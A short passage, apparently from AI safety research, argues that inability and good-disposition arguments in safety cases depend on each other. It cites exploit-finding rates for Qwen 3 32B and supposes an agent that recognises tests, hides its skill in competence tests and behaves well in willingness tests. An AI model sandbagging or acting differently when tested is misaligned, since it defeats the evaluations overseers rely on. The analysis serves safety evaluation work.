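The two arguments partly depend on each other. An agent's failure when testers tried hard to make it succeed is evidence of inability only if the agent was willing to show what it could do. A tester who never asked Qwen 3 32B to look for exploits would have put its ability at under 5% instead of 35%. Evidence of good disposition also assumes ability, since an agent deserves no credit for not taking a shortcut it couldn't find.

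This affects how much a developer gains by making both arguments. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But an agent that could recognise tests might hide its skill in tests of competence and behave well in tests of willingness, which would defeat both arguments. In the worst case, the chance that both are wrong is still 10%, the same as for one argument alone.
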